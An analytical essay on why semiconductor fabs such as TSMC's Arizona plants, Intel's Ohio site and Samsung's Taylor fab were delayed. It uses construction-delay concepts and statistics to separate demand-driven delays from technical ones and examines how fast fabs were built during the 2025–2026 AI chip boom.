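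There are three reasons to believe Liu anyway. His explanation fits the stage of the work, because TSMC had a building and was trying to equip it. A company looking for an excuse to save money would more likely have postponed tool deliveries, as Samsung did at Taylor, than flown in technicians. And TSMC kept its fab at Kumamoto, Japan, on schedule through the same slump. That fab makes older kinds of chip and is partly owned by customers, so it is imperfect evidence, but it shows that TSMC was not delaying every new site.

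The Japan Times reported that TSMC had blamed higher costs as well as a lack of skilled labour. An owner who is willing to pay can overcome high costs, but skilled installers are harder to get because training them or bringing them from abroad takes time. A customer desperate for 4-nanometre chips from Arizona might have persuaded TSMC to send more people, which would probably have shortened the delay but not eliminated it.

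The fab was hardly late in the end. In January 2024 TSMC said the fab was on track for the first half of 2025, and a year later it told investors that high-volume production had begun in the last quarter of 2024. Fortune (2023) gives the original target as late 2024, so TSMC recovered nearly all the time it had expected to lose. Either the training, visiting technicians and a new agreement with local building unions worked better than TSMC had hoped, or the date it set in 2023 was cautious.

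### TSMC's second Arizona fab

TSMC planned to open a second fab on the site in 2026 and make 3-nanometre chips there. In January 2024 its chairman, Liu, postponed the opening to 2027 or 2028, and this time his explanation was much less definite. He told analysts that the shell was under construction but TSMC was still discussing which process to put in it. The choice, he said, depended partly on "how much incentives" the American government could provide (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). Liu added that what TSMC installs in most of its overseas fabs depends on what customers in the area want at the time, according to MarketBeat.

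A third possible cause of the second fab's delay is that the first fab was late. TSMC originally planned the two fabs for 2024 and 2026. If it kept the two-year gap, moving the first to 2025 would move the second to 2027, which would not explain a date of 2028. The analyst who had asked about the second fab wanted to know whether it would still follow two years after the first. Liu agreed that there would be a gap, but did not say how much of the change came from it. Some of the second fab's delay may therefore have come from the shortage of tool installers, especially if TSMC meant to use the same people on both fabs.

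Customers wanted 3-nanometre chips, so weak demand as a cause of the delay also needs explaining. On the same call, TSMC said it expected its revenue from these chips to more than triple in 2024. It was expanding capacity for them in Taiwan but lacked a strong reason to make them in Arizona.

Some illustrative figures show why that could hold back a fab even when the process was selling well. Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000 and costs $8,000 to make in Taiwan or $11,000 in Arizona:

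| | TSMC has room in Taiwan | Taiwan is full |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if made in Arizona | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Profit without the Arizona fab | $12,000 | None, because the sale is lost |
| Gain from having the Arizona fab | −$3,000 | $9,000 |

When TSMC's fabs in Taiwan have spare capacity, it earns $3,000 less by making the wafer in Arizona instead, unless the customer pays more for a chip made in America or the government makes up the difference. Once the Taiwan fabs are full, making the same wafer in Arizona adds $9,000 to TSMC's profit, so the company would want the Arizona fab even without a subsidy.

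The real gap in costs is uncertain, but TSMC said in July 2023 that its overseas fabs had higher initial costs because they were smaller and had less developed suppliers. Its stated policy is that overseas decisions depend on customers' needs and "a necessary level of government support". The two causes are linked here too, because the amount of support TSMC needs depends on how much customers want the capacity.

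TSMC and the Commerce Department largely settled the subsidy question in April 2024, when they reached a preliminary agreement. TSMC then set production for 2028, the later of the two years Liu had mentioned, instead of restoring the 2026 date, and added 2-nanometre chips to the plan. If the subsidy had been the only obstacle, one would expect an earlier date, though TSMC had lost some time by then and the new process may have needed more.

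TSMC brought the date forward only when demand rose. In July 2025 it told investors that the building was complete and that it was working to start production several quarters earlier because American customers were interested. By April 2026 the target was the second half of 2027, and the plant was again due to make 3-nanometre chips, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). On that call a Bank of America analyst said 3-nanometre chips were severely undersupplied. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said the company was trying to "pull in all the equipment" it could.

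TSMC had already finished the building, so it pulled forward the installation of tools and the start of production. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the first tools would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. On 5 December, the day after TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab, GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gave the same target for production at the second fab, the second half of 2027.

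Because of strong demand, the fab should now open up to a year and a half sooner than it would have under the 2028 plan, but still at least six months later than TSMC first intended. The tools were also due to arrive more than a year after the building was completed. TSMC probably spent some of that time fitting out the cleanroom, because companies often call a fab's construction complete before its utilities are ready. It may also have had to wait for equipment makers. Wei said in April 2026 that supply was still very tight and that TSMC was working with its suppliers to speed things up.

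### Two delays on one site

The two Arizona fabs stand on the same site and have the same owner, the same permit authorities and much the same pool of workers:

| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Original opening date | 2024 | 2026 |
| Date after the delay | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Stage when TSMC announced the delay | Installing tools | Building the shell, process undecided |
| Reason TSMC gave | Too few skilled installers | Customer demand and government incentives |
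| Later change | Opened in the last quarter of 2024 | Now due in the second half of 2027 |

The difficulty of building in the United States mostly explains the delay to TSMC's first Arizona fab, where the work had run into trouble. It is a much less convincing explanation for the delay to the second. In January 2024, TSMC had not yet decided what to make there, so it could not have used more equipment installers.

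The delays also ended differently. TSMC shortened the first by training workers and bringing in experienced ones, while the wider market was only beginning to recover. It shortened the second after customers asked for more capacity. How each delay ended is some of the best evidence of its cause, because a company's stated reasons may be incomplete, but it has to deal with the real obstacle before it can move faster. The evidence from the second delay is less clear, because by 2025 TSMC also had workers who had already equipped one fab in Arizona, which must have made it easier to promise an earlier date for the next.

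By slowing construction so early in Ohio, Intel left itself less able to respond when demand rose than TSMC was at its second Arizona fab. Both companies postponed a fab when they saw no urgent need for it, and both later faced more demand than they could meet. TSMC had kept building while demand was uncertain, so when customers wanted more chips it had a finished building and could bring the opening date forward. Intel also had a finished building at Fab 62, which it is now equipping. In Ohio it had saved more money by waiting, but it was still putting up the frame.

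## How to tell a demand-driven delay from a technical one

Two of TSMC's Arizona fabs were delayed for different reasons, and the clearest evidence was how each delay ended. Most cases offer less evidence. Outsiders see a quiet building site and a company statement, and a site whose owner is waiting for customers can look much like one with technical problems.

Courts and arbitrators face a similar problem when a building project finishes late. The contractor and the client blame each other, and one often argues that it slowed down on purpose because the other was already late. Specialists in construction disputes have developed tests for that argument, and most of these tests also work for fabs.

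### The critical path and concurrent delay

The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to disputes over construction delays, defines the critical path as the longest sequence of activities in a project, which determines when the project can finish. Activities off the critical path have float, which is the time they can lose without delaying the project.

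A new fab needs customers as well as builders, and either can delay production. Suppose a foundry could have a fab ready 36 months after breaking ground, but its first customer won't have a chip ready to manufacture until month 60. The customer's work is then on the critical path, and the builders could finish up to 24 months late without delaying production.

| Time lost to technical trouble | Fab ready | Customer's chip ready | Production starts | Delay if the chip had been ready by month 36 |
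|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 60 | Month 60 | None |
| 10 months | Month 46 | Month 60 | Month 60 | 10 months |
| 24 months | Month 60 | Month 60 | Month 60 | 24 months |
| 30 months | Month 66 | Month 60 | Month 66 | 30 months |

Production starts in month 60 whether the builders lost no time or two years. If they lost exactly two years, either cause alone would have delayed production by that much. This is concurrent delay. For disputes, the society defines it as two events, one the client's responsibility and the other the contractor's, that delay completion at the same time. The society expects true concurrent delay to be rare.

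A shorter technical problem is harder to classify. The society gives the example of a contractor who will finish five weeks late, on 25 February. The client then orders a change that alone would have caused a two-week delay in the first half of February. The society recommends treating the contractor as the only cause, because the client's change did not make the project any later.

That rule is wrong for working out how fast a project could have gone, though it may be reasonable for deciding who pays. Without the contractor's delay, the client's change would still have delayed the project by two weeks. Similarly, a fab with 10 months of technical trouble would have opened 10 months late even if a customer had been waiting. Those 10 months are technical delay, and only the other 14 are demand-driven.

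The dates also have to be precise enough to show which problem came first. *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (Hoshino, Livengood and Carson, 2011), a guide from the cost engineers' association AACE International, explains that analysts find more concurrent delays when they compare delays month by month than when they compare them day by day. Outsiders often know a fab's dates only to the nearest quarter, so causes that followed one another can easily seem simultaneous.

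### Proving that a company chose to go slowly

In construction disputes, pacing means slowing one part of a project because another part is already late. Hoshino and colleagues describe a client who is late approving the purchase of some equipment and a contractor who is late putting up the steel for it. If the contractor slowed down because it knew the equipment would be late, the two delays are really one, and the client caused it.

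Spinelli and Zack (2014), in *Pacing Delays*, sum up the contractor's reasoning as "Why should I hurry up and wait?" They cite American contract appeals boards that have accepted this reasoning, as long as the slower work does not itself delay completion. Clients can also pace a project, for example by delivering equipment later than planned because the contractor is not ready for it.

A contractor that fell behind through its own fault has an obvious reason to claim later that it was pacing, or slowing down on purpose. Hoshino and colleagues therefore look for an earlier delay that gave it a reason to slow down, and for proof that it could have returned to normal speed. Evidence that it made the decision at the time also helps, but they do not require it because contractors very rarely give written notice.

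A contractor that says it slowed down on purpose has to show that it could have gone faster, because otherwise its decision to slow down made no difference. *Concurrent Delays and Pacing in Construction Contractor Delay Claims* describes pacing as a delay that the contractor could have avoided if necessary. If the contractor was short of electricians and would have been just as late anyway, the delay was technical, even if it meant to go slowly.

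A chipmaker's lack of buyers comes before the construction delay and is often fairly easy to establish. There is sometimes also good evidence that the company slowed construction on purpose, such as Intel's message to its Ohio employees. It is harder to show that the company could have built faster, because nobody sees how fast it would have built with customers waiting. The company's other sites are probably the best guide. Intel kept building in Arizona while it slowed down in Ohio, so it had not lost the ability to build fabs.

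Progress before the slowdown is also useful evidence. In *To pace or not to pace?*, Lakha advises contractors to use an up-to-date schedule to show that the work they want to slow down is going as planned. A fab that was already a year behind when demand fell probably had other problems.

A project can also lose the ability to speed up during the wait. In an example from Spinelli and Zack, a contractor is preparing a hotel for air-handling units due on 1 July. In May the client says they will not arrive until 15 October, so the contractor considers laying off half of its crews. In July the client brings the date forward to 1 September. If the contractor has made the layoffs, the remaining crews may not be ready in time. Buyers in 2023 or 2024 could have prevented most of Intel's delay in Ohio, so it is still mostly demand-driven, even though the buyers who came in 2026 were too late to reverse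 it.

### What an outsider can check

It is safer to start with a late fab and consider every possible cause than to start with the slump of 2023, because an analyst will find plenty of fabs the slump might have delayed. The Society of Construction Law notes that experts generally regard starting with the delay as more reliable once a project is over.

The stage at which work stopped is usually easiest to find out. An owner that doubts demand should stop before paying for tools, so an empty shell or cleanroom suggests that the owner is waiting for demand. Trouble during tool installation, as at TSMC's first Arizona fab, is more likely to be technical. But a company with an unreliable process may also leave its cleanroom empty because it does not know which tools to buy. Weak demand can also delay a fab that already has its tools. EconoTimes reports that depreciation may weigh on Samsung's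 early earnings from its fab in Taylor, Texas, so an owner with few orders would have some reason to delay production even after installing tools.

Tool orders are better evidence, because tools make up most of a factory's cost. If the equipment maker was late, the delay is technical, but if the buyer asked for a later delivery date, it was probably waiting for something. The reported postponement of Samsung's scanners for its Taylor factory is some of the best evidence that Samsung was waiting for customers. If an owner diverts tools from one site to another, it must have had a use for them, and the first site was either unready or less urgent.

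Tool orders can mislead too. An owner will postpone deliveries if its cleanroom is late, which is a technical reason. To qualify for public money, it may also install some tools before it needs them, as Samsung may have done at Taylor.

Low chip prices and idle production lines make it more plausible that an owner is waiting for demand. Utilisation, the share of existing capacity in use, is often a better guide than prices, because a company with idle lines has little need for new ones even when prices are good. Both figures need to match the company and location of the delayed factory. In January 2024, for example, TSMC's 3-nanometre chips were selling well, but the company had no pressing need to make them in Arizona.

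Current prices can mislead because the owner's decision depends on the price it expects when the fab opens. Hoshino and colleagues distinguish hindsight from "blindsight", their term for judging events using only what people knew at the time. Blindsight is the right way to work out why an owner stopped. If a company halted a fab in 2023 because it expected weak prices in 2025, it was waiting for demand even if its forecast was wrong. Hindsight is better for working out how long the fab would have taken otherwise.

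If several rivals stop building within a few months of each other, they probably have a common reason. The memory makers cut investment at about the same time in 2022 and 2023 while building in different countries, so local labour or permit problems are unlikely to explain the cuts. But a common reason can also be technical, such as a worldwide shortage of parts for tools.

Comparing rivals is less informative for foundries, because one can be full while another has no customers. TSMC's success in Arizona does not show whether buyers avoided Samsung's Taylor fab because of its yields, its reputation or something else.

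The most useful test is probably how fast work resumes after orders arrive, because it shows whether the owner could have gone faster. SK Hynix restarted its M15X plant and was installing tools 18 months later, after less active work than it had originally planned. If the company had been using the slump to hide a serious construction problem, the problem should have appeared after the restart.

Even this test can mislead. A slow restart may only mean that the crews had left, while a fast one may mean that engineers fixed a technical problem during the pause and customers ordered because of it. At Taylor, part of the wait after Samsung signed Tesla was for Tesla's chip rather than the fab. It is also too early to say Taylor has passed the test, because Samsung still has to achieve the competitive yields that Liang considers decisive.

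Companies' own explanations are the least reliable evidence, because they often have reasons to mislead:

- A foundry without customers may blame permits or labour, because buyers are wary of a foundry that other buyers have avoided.
- A foundry with poor yields may prefer to blame the market.
- A company seeking subsidies has a reason to say that the project depends on them.
- A company that has promised a government a completion date may want the delay to seem beyond its control.

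A company's explanation for a delay deserves more weight if it hurts the company or if lying would be risky. Intel's admission to investors that it had failed to win a significant outside foundry customer meets both conditions, while Samsung's statement that it had paused its P5 fab at Pyeongtaek for an inspection meets neither. Unofficial statements can also be useful, though they may not stay public for long. Nam reports that a Samsung engineer announced on LinkedIn that the Tesla chip was ready for manufacture at Taylor, then deleted the post after it made the news.

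These tests are not independent. A slump makes prices fall, rivals stop building and owners postpone tools, so an analyst could count three signs of weak demand at a fab that also had serious technical trouble. The speed of the restart and the company's record elsewhere are better guides to technical trouble, so they should count for more when the other evidence conflicts.

### What a paced project shows about building time

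Including paced projects in an average makes fabs look slower to build than they are. Let T be the number of months a fab would take if its owner built without waiting for demand, and N the number of months until the owner needs it. An owner that can foresee both will finish at the later of the two:

*recorded time = the larger of T and N*

If T is larger, the recorded time is T. If N is larger, an outsider learns only that T was no longer than the recorded time. Statisticians call such a figure left-censored because the true value lies below it, to its left on a number line.

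Real owners often misjudge demand. An owner might stop building at the shell, get orders sooner than expected and then need two more years to finish, so that the fab opens later than both T and N. The recorded time is still an upper limit on T, so the argument holds.

Here is an illustrative sample of five fabs:

| Fab | Did the owner pace the work? | Recorded time | What it shows about T |
|---|---|---|---|
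| A | No | 30 months | 30 months |
| B | No | 34 months | 34 months |
| C | No | 38 months | 38 months |
| D | Yes | 60 months | 60 months or less |
| E | Yes | 96 months | 96 months or less |

The plain average is 51.6 months, far longer than any of the unpaced fabs took. It is that high only because the calculation counts the paced fabs' upper limits as measurements.

A standard way to combine measurements with upper limits is to find the mean and spread that make all the records most likely. For these five fabs, the quantity to maximise is:

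*f(30) × f(34) × f(38) × F(60) × F(96)*

Here f(x) is the probability density for a building time of x months, and F(x) is the probability of a time of x months or less. If building times follow a bell curve, the three unpaced fabs alone give a mean of 34 months and a standard deviation of about 3.3. On that curve, a fab would almost certainly take less than 60 months, so F(60) and F(96) are very close to one and the estimated mean stays at 34 months.

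In this sample, leaving out the paced fabs gives the same result, but that is not always so. If a sixth fab had opened in 33 months even though its owner had paced it, T for that fab could be at most 33, and the estimated mean would fall to about 33.

With only three fabs, A, B and C, the usual 95 per cent range for the mean runs from 24 to 44 months, so the correction removes a large bias but leaves plenty of uncertainty. The analyst also has to decide which fabs were paced without looking at how long they took, because assuming that a 96-month fab must have been waiting for customers will produce a short average whatever actually caused the delay.

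An outsider who knows the dates of a halt, as at M15X, can learn more by subtracting its length than by using an upper limit. This doesn't work for a site like Ohio, where Intel slowed the work without a clear halt.

### Two ways the correction can fail

A pause can hide technical trouble that would have delayed the fab anyway. Suppose fab D had a process problem that would have kept it from opening before month 50, even with customers waiting. Its true T would then be 50, which would raise the estimated mean from 34 to 38. Samsung's low 2-nanometre yields may have been such a problem at Taylor.

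A method used in construction disputes has a similar limit. The analyst takes the schedule as it happened, removes one delay and recalculates the finish date. The Society of Construction Law points out that this date can move earlier only as far as the next-longest sequence of work allows. For a paused fab, an outsider may be unable to tell how long that sequence would have been. If the owner stopped work in month 12, the record won't include any problem the builders would have run into in month 30.

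The correction can also fail because companies that lack customers may be slower builders. It assumes that fabs D and E would have taken about as long as the others if their owners had hurried. Suppose they would actually have needed 51 months each, 50% longer than the average for A, B and C. The true mean for all five would then be 40.8 months. The mistake would not be visible in the records, because the recorded times for D and E, 60 and 96 months, are both longer than 51.

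This objection is fairly strong for foundries, because a company whose engineers struggle with a new process may lose customers and also take longer to bring its fabs into production. The objection is weaker for memory makers, because a slump affects good and bad builders alike. SK Hynix's M15X needed about as much active work as Samsung's P3, so there is no sign that SK Hynix was unusually slow.

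Both failures make the corrected mean too low, while ignoring the pacing makes it too high. The true mean for the sample's five fabs is at most 51.6 months, and 34 months is probably an optimistic estimate.

### Verdicts on the main cases

The table below applies the tests to the main delays. High confidence means roughly a nine-in-ten chance that the verdict is right, medium about three in four, and low a little better than even. These probabilities are judgements. If a fab wasn't ready when customers arrived, the time then spent getting it ready counts as part of the earlier delay that left it unready. This matters for Taylor after July 2025 and for Ohio in 2026.

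| Delay | Main evidence for the verdict | Main reason for doubt | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, 2023–24 | Falling prices, rivals cutting investment, quick work after the restart | Only six months of work before the halt, so little time for trouble to appear | Demand-driven | High |
| Samsung P5, 2024–25 | Stopped before the main spending, heavy losses, empty space in P4 | Market already recovering, trouble with high-bandwidth memory, possible redesign | Demand-driven | High until mid-2024, medium afterwards |
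| Intel Fab 42, 2014–17 | Building nearly complete but left empty, enough capacity at other fabs | Intel was keeping it for a later process | Demand-driven | High |
| Intel Fab 42, 2017–20 | Slow to finish after Intel committed the money, intended process not ready | Intel may have been in no hurry | Mostly technical | Medium |
| Samsung Taylor, first delay, announced in 2023 | Planned 4-nanometre process already running on other lines | Subsidy and permit problems | Mostly demand-driven | Medium |
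| Samsung Taylor, September 2024 to July 2025 | No anchor customer, but also very low reported 2-nanometre yields | Tesla signed before Samsung had proved its yields | Mixed, with neither cause clearly larger | Low |
| Intel Ohio | Slowed before the expensive stage, kept building in Arizona, told staff it was matching demand | Shortage of money, optimistic original date | Mostly demand-driven | Medium |
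| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Tools arrived only once Intel was short of capacity | Shortage of money, little public explanation | Mostly demand-driven | Low |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Trouble during tool installation, technicians flown in from Taiwan | Announced in a slump, with spare capacity in Taiwan | Mostly technical | Medium |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Process still undecided, date brought forward when customers wanted more | Subsidy talks, knock-on effects from the first fab | Mostly demand-driven | Medium |
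| Micron New York | Longer building schedule adopted while memory prices were rising | Micron was giving priority to Idaho | Mostly technical | Low |

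## How fast plants are built when demand is not the limit

The AI boom of 2025 and 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how fast chip plants can be built when owners have little reason to wait, because buyers want more leading-edge processors and memory than the industry can make. Delays at plants for those chips should mostly be technical. Studying this period is simpler than removing waiting time from older records, which requires guessing how fast the owner could have built.

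The best evidence comes from TSMC, because it has the most customers and publishes the most about its plans. In October 2026 it told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 2026). Three months earlier, an analyst had asked whether demand for its most advanced chips exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent, or by more. C.C. Wei, who runs the company, would not give a number but called the difference "a very big gap" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

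The test does not cover the whole industry. On the same call, Wei said demand for older kinds of chip was weak outside a few products, such as power-management chips for AI data centres. A company building a fab for those older chips may still be waiting for buyers.

### TSMC's estimates of building time

In April 2026, Wei estimated that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. On that schedule, a fab started in January 2026 would begin production between January 2028 and January 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

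In January, TSMC said it would invest $52–56 billion in 2026. Wei expected the spending to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and said the company was preparing supply for 2028 and 2029 (TSMC, 2026). In the meantime, it would try to get more wafers out of its existing fabs.

In July Wei gave a much longer figure of five to seven years, which includes developing a new process such as A14, the successor to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, as well as building the capacity and ramping it up. A company adding another fab for a process that already works can skip the development, so three to five years is the better estimate for more 3-nanometre chips, and five to seven for the first chips of a new generation.

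Wei had a reason to make fabs sound slow to build, since an established foundry gains if its customers believe it. He gave the April estimate when asked about competitors, including Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories, and added that there were "no shortcuts". But the estimate is consistent with what other companies have done. Samsung started production at its P3 fab about two years after breaking ground, and SK Hynix needed about 24 months of active work to get M15X ready for its first tools.

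The estimate is no shorter than VerWey's historical average of about 22 months, which includes any time owners spent waiting. If waiting had greatly inflated that average, a company building as fast as it could should finish in much less time. The comparison is rough because leading-edge fabs are larger and more complicated than most of those in the sample. Still, it suggests that weak demand can greatly delay particular fabs, such as Intel's in Ohio, but adds much less to the average across several hundred.

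TSMC's dates for new 3-nanometre capacity give a further check:

| Fab | Production date given in April 2026 | Production date given in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new fab | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |
| Tainan, further new fab | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |

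None of the dates slipped in those six months. TSMC announced the last fab in October 2026, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. Production is due 15 to 20 months later, which is less than Wei's minimum of two years. TSMC has probably prepared the site already, or even begun a building it had meant for something else.

### More fabs at once

TSMC has responded to the boom mainly by building more fabs at the same time. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, described the expansion at an industry forum in Taiwan on 2 September 2026. TSMC used to build four or five fabs at once and now has 13 under way in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026).

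That is about four times as many, though the comparison slightly favors TSMC. On the July call, Wei said the 13 Taiwanese plants included some for advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together, and that TSMC would build them "over the next several years". So some may be little more than plans. The October total also varies within one source, 张's *台积电法说会*, which gives nearly 25 projects in the summary and nearly 20 factories in the transcript.

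Hou also said that by July, TSMC's forecast of its quarterly tool purchases had risen to 1.9 times its December 2025 level. Hou had not seen demand grow so fast in 30 years, 林 (2026) reported in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*. Reports disagree about the first-quarter figure. 박 gives 1.25 times the December level, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* gives 1.5. If the lower figure is right, more than 70 per cent of the increase came after March, so suppliers had only a few months to react to most of it. If the higher figure is right, more than half of the increase had come by the end of March.

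TSMC's investment budget rose much less than its tool forecast. The midpoint of its budget range for 2026 rose 15 per cent, from $54 billion in January to $62 billion in July. Timing presumably explains part of the gap, because TSMC will receive and pay for many of the extra tools in 2027 or later. But Wei said in July that TSMC was paying higher prices for its tools, which makes the gap harder to explain.

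Two TSMC executives seem to disagree about whether anything is holding the company back. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that TSMC did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. In September the other executive, Hou, said that the company could not meet demand even with nearly 20 fabs in progress, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026). The biggest constraint was a shortage of construction workers, and toolmakers were also under pressure to deliver, according to *台积电历史性扩张* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

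Both statements can be true. Huang was talking about TSMC's plan, which the company had presumably drawn up knowing how many workers and tools it could get, while Hou was talking about demand. A company can have enough tools for the fabs it has decided to build and still wish it could build more.

Hou's account is more useful for working out what limits TSMC, because Huang was reassuring shareholders and the company's other statements are closer to Hou's. A month before Huang spoke, Wei described shortages of power, chip capacity, equipment and supplies further up the chain, as Chen reported in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (2026). At about the same time, Wei said TSMC was speeding up its expansion because it was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). By October, Huang himself was telling investors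 that tool supply was tight.

Money is plainly not what limits TSMC. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$920 billion, and it invested less than half of that, NT$443 billion. At the end of September it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, $20 billion more than in March. It invested $40.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, so to reach the bottom of its full-year range of $60–64 billion, it would have to invest $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 41 per cent more than in the third. This may mean nothing, because companies often pay for equipment unevenly, but late deliveries of tools would produce the same pattern.

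TSMC's caution still plays some part. Wei told investors in July that every customer gave him an honest forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC plans for less than its customers request. It also checks that their data centres are being built, and said in October that it had sent its own teams to inspect sites in the United States. The timetable for its latest $100 billion of investment in Arizona depends on the market. This caution probably affects how many fabs TSMC starts more than how fast it finishes each one, because once it decides to build in a market this short of chips, it has no reason to go slowly.

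TSMC's earlier caution matters more. Its investment fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to $30.4 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. If a fab takes two to three years to build, most of the fabs TSMC lacks in 2026 are ones it did not start in 2023 and 2024. Although a lack of buyers is not delaying TSMC's fabs now, part of today's shortage comes from decisions it made when demand was weak and few people foresaw how many chips AI would need.

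### Where the time saved in the boom came from

Several chipmakers have brought opening dates forward since the boom began. The largest gains come from ending pauses or using existing space rather than from faster building.

| Project | What changed | Approximate gain | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Production moved from 2028 to the third quarter of 2027 | 4–17 months | Ending a delay |
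| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Bought a cleanroom instead of building one | About a year | Existing space |
| SK Hynix M15X | 24 months of active work instead of the 28 planned | 4 months | Faster building |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | Opening moved from May to February 2027 | 3 months | Faster building |
| Samsung P5 | Arrival of tools may move from July or August 2027 to May or June | 2 months | Faster building |
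| Micron Boise, first new fab | First wafers moved from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027 | A few months at most | Faster building |

Ending a pause saves time only compared with the delayed schedule. TSMC's second Arizona fab and Samsung's P5 will both still open later than first planned. Each company is recovering part of the time it gave up, which is weak evidence of how fast it could build another fab from bare ground.

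Buying an existing cleanroom can be faster than building a new fab. In January 2026 Micron said it would buy a fab site at Tongluo, including a 300,000-square-foot cleanroom, from the Taiwanese foundry PSMC for $1.8 billion. It expected to complete the purchase in the second quarter and to have substantial output 13 to 20 months later, in the second half of 2027. Wei's estimate for a new fab is two to three years.

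TSMC is converting some of its own tools from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and closing two old fabs that process small wafers to use their space for leading-edge work. It has also discussed using capacity at Terafab, on the condition that TSMC would run the factory, according to 张. Wei said in January that productivity improvements of one or two per cent were in effect "free" output.

These measures seem to work quickly. The 3-nanometre process brought in 25 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33 per cent in the third, while total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue grew by about 70 per cent in six months. None of the new 3-nanometre fabs had opened by then. Some of the growth will have come from higher prices and seasonal demand for phones, but a good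 part must have come from extra wafers.

Conversions cannot go on for long. Each 5-nanometre tool that TSMC converts can no longer be used for 5-nanometre chips. When Micron buys another company's cleanroom, the world gains working cleanroom space only if the seller was not using it. The supply of empty buildings is also shrinking. Samsung is filling P4, customers have reportedly taken all the capacity of its first Taylor fab, and Intel has begun equipping Fab 62.

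Much of that empty space is left over from the last slump. Companies that put up shells and then stopped had longer recorded lead times, but the industry could fill those buildings quickly once demand returned. Chipmakers therefore look faster than they are in the first year or two of a boom. Once the shells are full, each addition takes as long as a new fab.

The time saved by faster building is small. M15X, P5 and the first Yongin fab each gained two to four months on a project of about two years, or roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The real saving may be smaller, because the original schedules may have been cautious. A gain at one stage can also disappear at the next. At P5, Samsung started full-scale work on the cleanroom about six months earlier than planned, but it has discussed moving the tools forward by only about two months, and production is still due in 2028. The July tool date may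 already have included part of the six months. If it didn't, something other than the cleanroom, most likely the tools, is now on the critical path.

South Korea plans to open new fabs two years ahead of schedule. Because a fab takes only two to three years to build, most of that gain would have to come from starting construction sooner. That may be realistic, since projects there can spend years waiting for land, power and water. SK Hynix announced its Yongin site in 2019 but began building the first fab there only in 2025, partly because of disputes over permits and water. If the plan works, it will therefore show that the government had been a large cause of delay, not that crews can build a fab in a year.

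### Caution among toolmakers

If a fab is late because its tools have not arrived, the delay is technical. But the toolmaker may be short of capacity because it saw weak demand two or three years earlier and put off its own expansion.

Toolmakers face the same decision as chipmakers. They have to build factories, train staff and persuade their own suppliers to expand before they know how many machines they will sell. Their sales are also more volatile, because chipmakers buy most of their tools to grow. Suppose a chipmaker with 100 tools normally adds seven a year. This is similar to TSMC, whose capacity 박 reports has usually grown by about 5 to 9 per cent a year. If the chipmaker decides to grow by 14 per cent, its tool orders double. If it goes back to 7 per cent, they halve, even though its output is still rising. If it stops growing, it orders almost nothing but replacements.

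Economists call this effect the accelerator. It gives toolmakers a good reason not to build for the peak of a boom, and it helps explain Hou's figures. A forecast that nearly doubles in seven months is alarming for a supplier because it might halve just as fast.

The clearest evidence comes from ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. In November 2022 ASML told investors that it aimed to have the capacity to make 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. It sold 48 in 2025. In the intervening years, memory makers cut their investment and several foundry fabs fell behind schedule. ASML lowered its 2025 sales forecast in October 2024, citing delayed fabs at some customers as one reason. In July 2026 an analyst on TSMC's call said ASML had announced the day before that it would add EUV capacity for 2028.

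Counting machines overstates the shortfall. ASML's newest standard EUV scanner can process about 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. If all 48 had been the newer model, they could have done the work of 66 older ones, which is still about a quarter less than the target.

Waiting times for chipmaking tools rise and fall with demand. In June 2022, near the end of the last boom, TrendForce reported that chipmakers were waiting 18 to 30 months for most tools, compared with three to six months before the pandemic. One cause was that toolmakers were themselves short of chips. The slump then eased much of the shortage, but it returned with demand in 2026, and longer delivery times threaten P5. Neither shortage lasted long enough, or came with enough warning, for toolmakers to expand in time.

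How much of a tool shortage comes from earlier caution depends on how strong the boom is. Suppose a toolmaker had planned to be able to make 90 machines a year but stopped at 50 because its customers were delaying their fabs. The figures are illustrative:

| Orders a year in the boom | Shortage with capacity of 50 | Shortage if it had reached 90 | Share due to earlier caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 80% |
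| 150 | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 200 | 150 | 110 | 27% |

Caution during the slump explains most of the shortage in a moderate boom but much less of it in a very strong one, because even the original plan would then have been far too small.

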